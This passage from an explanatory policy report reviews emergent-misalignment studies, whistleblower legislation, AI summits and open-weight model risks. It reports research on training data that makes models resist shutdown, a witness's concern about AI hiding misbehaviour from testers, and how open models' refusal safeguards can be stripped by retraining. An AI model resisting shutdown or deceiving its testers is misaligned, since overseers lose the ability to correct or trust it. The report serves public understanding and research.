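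The main evidence against her view comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, after training models to write insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned on risky financial data, its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%.

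Other researchers doubt that the effect is so general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. It had seemed easy to reverse, but that largely ceased to be true once they controlled for answer length. These findings make emergent misalignment less alarming, but they do little to support Mitchell's argument. If something as trivial as answer length can matter, a datasheet that describes a dataset's subject and sources may omit the detail that affects the model's behavior.

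*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of human foresight. The researchers chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and acting distressed. They used an automated search to produce datasets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers each, and kept 6,575 datasets that made a small model show one of the behaviours more often.

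Machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 of these datasets and guessed what behaviour each would cause. The 21 people who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. A leading AI model scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which most of the datasets caused.

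The researchers searched for data that would surprise people, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary data has such effects. The changes in behaviour were often modest, and some didn't recur when the researchers repeated the training. But 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried. The side effects seem to come mainly from the data rather than from one model, which is what a science of training data would need.

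*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a start on that science. The researchers tried to predict, before training, how models would misbehave, using 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. An AI auditor read each dataset and rated how strongly and broadly it pushed towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula combined those ratings with how common each failure was in general and how prone the model already was to it. The researchers fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on the 5 strongest, which is close to the experiment Mitchell had asked for.

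Given one case where a failure appeared and one where it didn't, the formula ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Leading AI models that read a sample of the data were right between 48% and 65% of the time, and chance is 50%. The tests used multiple-choice questions and datasets of 1,000 examples. When the team used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from real training data, models often improved on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

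*From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for examining how training on a dataset might change a model before that training takes place. The method condenses the dataset into a pattern of activity inside the model, then adds that pattern as the model answers questions. Because this requires access to the model's internals, a company or a confidential auditor could use the method on a closed model, but the public could not.

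The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concluded that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Mitchell was right that this research was badly neglected, but she was too confident about how much a careful developer could foresee before the field matured.

### Do present and existential risks need the same remedies?

Mitchell wrote that the remedies for current harms and for existential risk were "largely the same". Two fellow witnesses worried far more than she did about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person. Toner told the senators that many people inside the leading companies took AGI seriously and thought it could be dangerous. She said launch dates often determined how much safety work those companies did.

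Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony*, said AGI could arrive in as little as three years. He also said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him and hundreds of other engineers bypass its controls and steal models such as GPT-4.

Mitchell said she didn't know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She suggested building separate models for specific tasks, which would be easier to test and control. The leading companies have since built increasingly general systems instead.

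All three still asked for transparency, independent testing and protection for whistleblowers. Harris said that although his own work was on bias, elections and harm to children, he found almost no disagreement about policy when he met researchers who feared human extinction.

But some of the graver risks need other remedies. A detailed model card doesn't stop a spy from stealing the model. Saunders also feared systems that hide misbehaviour until after deployment, and such a system might do very well on the tests reported in its card. Mitchell's claim is sound for disclosure and oversight, but much weaker for security and for AI that deceives its testers.

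### What has become of her requests

Congress's most visible effort has been to protect whistleblowers, but no federal law has followed so far. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill in May 2025. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists Klobuchar, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn among its sponsors, all of whom had taken part in Mitchell's hearing. The bill would let workers who suffered retaliation get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026, Legisletter showed no action on the bill since its introduction. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written in favour of it.

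That June, Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) praised the proposals for covering any "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if no law forbids it. This would fix a problem that Toner and Saunders had both described, since ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. The proposals wouldn't fully answer Mitchell's complaint, because a worker would still have to show that a dismissal was retaliation.

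California has passed a narrower law, SB 53, which protects safety disclosures only when the danger involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also reduced the number of workers it covers. In October 2026 three House members from both parties proposed protecting whistleblowers at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). Their bill would come closer to protecting the whole technology sector, as Mitchell wanted.

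Federal rules on audits and disclosure are also still proposals. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal published in June 2026, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Mitchell had wanted audits to depend on a system's size and use, but the bill lists four companies and leaves out others, including Meta.

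Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators have gone further with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. It too would override state AI laws. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

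For now, much of what the leading US companies disclose is voluntary. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations called the companies' recent transparency commitments a step forward. But they said the companies decide how far such commitments go, and asked Congress to require independent audits.

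## Openness as a risk and as a safeguard at the AI summits

Governments discussed open models at international summits on AI, beginning at Bletchley Park in England on November 1 and 2, 2023. Hugging Face had a small part there and a larger one at the third summit, in Paris in February 2025. Official statements became much more favorable to openness between the two. The main objection to open weights remained, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and open models have since come closer to the best closed ones.

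### What Bletchley was for

Rishi Sunak's British government called the meeting to discuss "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The hosts had set five objectives: to agree on the risks, start a process for international cooperation, work out what safety measures developers should take, find areas for joint research, and show how AI could do good.

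The countries present agreed to a declaration on AI safety and backed a scientific report, to be led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some of them also agreed with leading developers that governments should test new models before release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names companies including Meta and Mistral, which both release open weights, but not Hugging Face. Its absence isn't surprising, since the plan concerned firms that build frontier models and Hugging Face mostly distributes other people's models.

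### Open release in the Bletchley papers

The most substantial discussion of open models took place at a roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its members accepted that open models help research and transparency, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). They were particularly concerned about misuse, because a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model after releasing it, and they wanted an open discussion of how to balance the benefits against this risk.

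Zeng himself had mixed feelings. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, he recalled how much his generation of computer scientists had gained from the free operating systems Linux and BSD, but wondered "whether the paradigm for open source can continue" for large AI models. The comparison with Linux is limited because programmers can read an operating system's code and see what it does, but nobody can yet read a model's billions of weights in the same way.

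Participants in other roundtables said less about openness. The international cooperation group noted that open-source models can spread quickly between countries. The scientists' group recommended discussing open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and thought model size mattered. Open-source models were on the national policymakers' agenda but don't appear in the published summary of their session.

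The UK Government's summary of the whole summit covered open-source models in one sentence, which said that they might pose particular safety risks but might also promote innovation and transparency, including in safety techniques. The sentence appears in a list of ideas for later summits, along with a suggestion that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Such a rule would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, because they have to find before launch some faults that the developer of a closed model could repair afterwards.

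### Hugging Face's part at Bletchley

Hugging Face was one of 40 "industry and related organisations" on the guest list, half of them headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*. No public account appears to identify or quote the company's delegate.

The UK government list also included Meta, Mistral, Stability AI, EleutherAI and the Mozilla Foundation, which all develop or support open models, so the favourable remarks about openness in the summaries cannot safely be attributed to Hugging Face.

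Hugging Face's page of policy documents lists about three dozen submissions, guides and statements, none of them addressed to a summit. The page is incomplete, since it omits Mitchell's 2024 Senate testimony, though that omission fits with her having appeared in a personal capacity. It includes a statement by Delangue for the opening Senate Insight Forum in September 2023, so he probably took part.

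The company's statements to British politicians outside the summit are better documented. Hugging Face's head of global policy, Irene Solaiman, appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on November 8, a week after Bletchley (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The session covered the merits of open and closed models, according to the committee's *Large language models* (2023). In its *Written evidence (LLM0019)*, Hugging Face told the same inquiry that it worked to make AI "accessible and broadly available to researchers for responsible development".

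### The Mozilla letter

Supporters of open models had made their case in an open letter just before the summit. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, worked on it with Camille François of Columbia University. The letter came out in October 2023 and gathered more than 1,800 signatures, according to Mozilla's *ROOST*.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* called openness "an antidote, not a poison". It conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but argued that the same is true of proprietary models and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

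Julien Chaumond, one of Hugging Face's three founders, signed the letter, as did Yacine Jernite, who later co-signed the company's Action Plan submission. Delangue and Mitchell are not among the 82 names displayed beneath the text, but the full list has 1,821 signatures, so they may still have signed.

The letter's argument about scrutiny is sound but limited. Its comparison with proprietary models is weaker because it leaves out the problem that Zeng's roundtable raised days later. A company that discovers criminals using its closed model can close their accounts, change the model or switch it off, but a company that has released the weights has no such control over copies already on other people's computers.

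Some of the signatories had official roles in government or at the summits. Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the Bletchley roundtable on AI's effects on society. Jean-Noël Barrot was France's digital minister, and Anne Bouverot became the French government's special envoy for the Paris summit.

### What Hugging Face joined or launched in Paris

After a summit in Seoul in May 2024, France hosted the AI Action Summit on February 10 and 11, 2025, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, helped lead it. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first day, according to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report*. OpenUK, which campaigns for open technology, was delighted by the change from Bletchley. Its chief executive, Amanda Brock, repeated a story that only the Chinese and French delegations had said "open source" at Bletchley in 2023, once each, though the roundtable summaries make that hard to believe.

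Hugging Face's part in Paris is much better documented than its part at Bletchley:

| Project | Purpose | Hugging Face's role | Size at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current AI | Paying for datasets, open-source tools and other AI work in the public interest | "Supporter", with Delangue as a "Champion" | $400 million |
| ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) | Free safety software for websites and developers | Launch partner | More than $27 million |
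| Coalition for Sustainable AI | Reducing AI's environmental footprint | Founding member | 91 partners |
| AI Energy Score | Rating models by the energy they use | Developer, with partners | 166 models |

Delangue was one of 11 industry figures who signed an open letter supporting Current AI, according to its announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). The core partners included the French government, Google and Salesforce. The announcement did not name Hugging Face as a core partner or funder, so the company's support may have been largely limited to endorsement.

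ROOST has more to do with whether openness can be a safeguard. Its tools are meant to help organisations detect, review and report child sexual abuse material, according to ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025). The founding partners included OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed. Common Crawl, a web archive, joined as a launch partner. Mitchell had suggested that the US government help check the archive for such material. In *Launching ROOST*, François, who had become ROOST's president, thanked Delangue, Thomas Wolf, Solaiman and Jernite for being "on the journey with us since the UK Safety Summit". She may have meant the Mozilla letter, so her thanks don't prove that any of them went to Bletchley.

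In *ROOST*, Jernite explained why the company joined, arguing that large developers tend to guard their safety tools as a competitive advantage, while small developers can't afford to build their own and sometimes can't get access to anyone else's. Shared tools would let small developers check a dataset before training on it and test a model before putting it into an application, instead of trying to catch everything at the end. Outsiders could also examine the choices built into the tools and object to them.

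This is a stronger argument for openness than most of those made at the summits, because it concerns safety software and doesn't depend on anyone releasing a powerful model. A small website that wants to remove abusive images gains a lot from free software. But like watermarks, the tools do nothing about people who choose not to use them.

François, Jernite and others had worked on the same theme at a meeting leading up to the Paris summit, with participants from both open and closed developers. They published the proceedings as *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025).

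The energy project shows more directly what outsiders can do with open weights. Hugging Face and its partners measured the energy that 166 models used on ten common tasks, such as summarising text and generating images, and planned to rate each model from one to five stars. They could test open models automatically but depended on developers to submit closed ones through a secure environment, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025). They named proprietary models with millions of daily users as a priority for future tests. Energy use isn't a safety risk of the kind discussed at Bletchley, but anyone who wants to check a closed developer's claims depends on the developer's cooperation in the same way.

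In the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Energy Star Ratings* (2025), Hugging Face listed Cohere, Meta, Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University as collaborators. Sasha Luccioni, Hugging Face's AI and climate lead, called the ratings a "major milestone for sustainable AI" in a statement that Salesforce published.

The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists Hugging Face among the coalition's founding members, along with Nvidia, L'Oréal, Baidu and several banks and utilities. Membership may not have required much. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch complained in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that the founding document only feigned resolve and lacked commitments.

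Hugging Face had said it would present its energy ratings at the summit, so some of its staff presumably attended. These announcements show what Delangue and his colleagues supported, but not whether any of them were there.

### From one sentence to a universal theme

The final statement in Paris, as quoted by OpenUK, called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and for countries to avoid market concentration. The passage lists "open" first among the qualities and gives no warning about it, whereas the chair at Bletchley had mentioned the risks of open-source models before their benefits.

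The passage is ambiguous, however, because "open" could refer to weights, research, standards or simply a willingness to cooperate. OpenUK noticed little debate in Paris about what open source means for AI. The comparison is also uneven, because the British text is a chair's record of a discussion and the French one is a statement for governments to sign. China signed the French statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

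Mozilla's chairwoman, Mitchell Baker, described Paris as a major shift. She wrote in Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* that open source had been "framed as a risk" at Bletchley, but that people now recognised it as essential to safety. She pointed to speeches by Modi, who said open-source systems could improve trust and reduce bias, and by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

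Baker was an advocate and sat on the summit's steering committee. She was right about the change in tone but exaggerated how one-sided Bletchley was, since its papers covered benefits as well as risks. Part of the change probably came from the choice of host. Baker and Bouverot had both signed the Mozilla letter, and France had a national champion in Mistral. DeepSeek's release of R1 three weeks earlier had also shown how competitive open models could be. These factors are not evidence that open models had become safer.

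*AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), described the same shift but criticised the organisers for making safety an afterthought just as company leaders were predicting radically more powerful systems. It called ROOST the summit's bright spot, which suggests that people who disagree about releasing weights can still agree about sharing safety tools.

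### The evidence on open weights

Bengio's group has published two editions of the report that governments requested at Bletchley. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which makes no policy recommendations. Its industry reviewers included Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but reviewers do not necessarily endorse the text. The British government planned to present the report at that year's summit in India. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for "responsible openness" in a foreword to the report.

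Both editions support the main claims on each side. Open weights allow the outside research that Delangue described, and they let developers adapt a model to a minority language or a specialised job such as taking medical notes.

The same access makes safeguards easy to remove. Someone running an open model can delete its filters, then train it on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses that work against similar closed ones. If the developer fixes a fault, users don't have to install the new version.

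Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio's team considered a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. A determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. Removal also depends on the platform acting, which was Harris's complaint about Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The most promising technical remedy is filtering the training data, which can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later, although the model may lose some useful abilities. Before releasing two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019, OpenAI retrained versions of them for harmful purposes as a test, and it reported that they stayed below its high-risk thresholds. This is roughly the pre-release test that Matheny had wanted. Such a test can't rule out that somebody will later find a more effective way to retrain the same weights.

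The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that the risk of releasing a model should be measured as marginal risk, meaning how much the release adds to the danger already posed by closed models, earlier open models and other technology. A model that repeats dangerous instructions people can already find with a search engine adds little risk.

Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release but can mislead over a series, as the 2026 edition warned. If each new model raised the yearly chance of a serious attack by 5% of its previous level, an invented figure, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. But after ten releases the chance would be 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times the original, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Regulators who use marginal risk therefore also need some limit on total risk.

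In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new closed models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio's team estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If so, open models should by now have reached roughly the general level of those 2025 systems, but without safeguards that a developer can enforce. The companies' tests did not prove that the danger exists, but their failure to rule it out is a good reason to test open models of that level thoroughly before release.

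Openness is most beneficial for models that are too weak to be dangerous, which make up most of what Hugging Face distributes. The case for restraint concerns the few most capable models. Their developers could combine an outside audit with a staged release, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared.

Governments have not agreed on when to require this. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, found that safety practices differ widely between developers and that no standards are commonly adopted. Companies that release weights still largely decide for themselves what to test before release, and Hugging Face, or Nvidia if it completes its purchase of the company, decides what to host.
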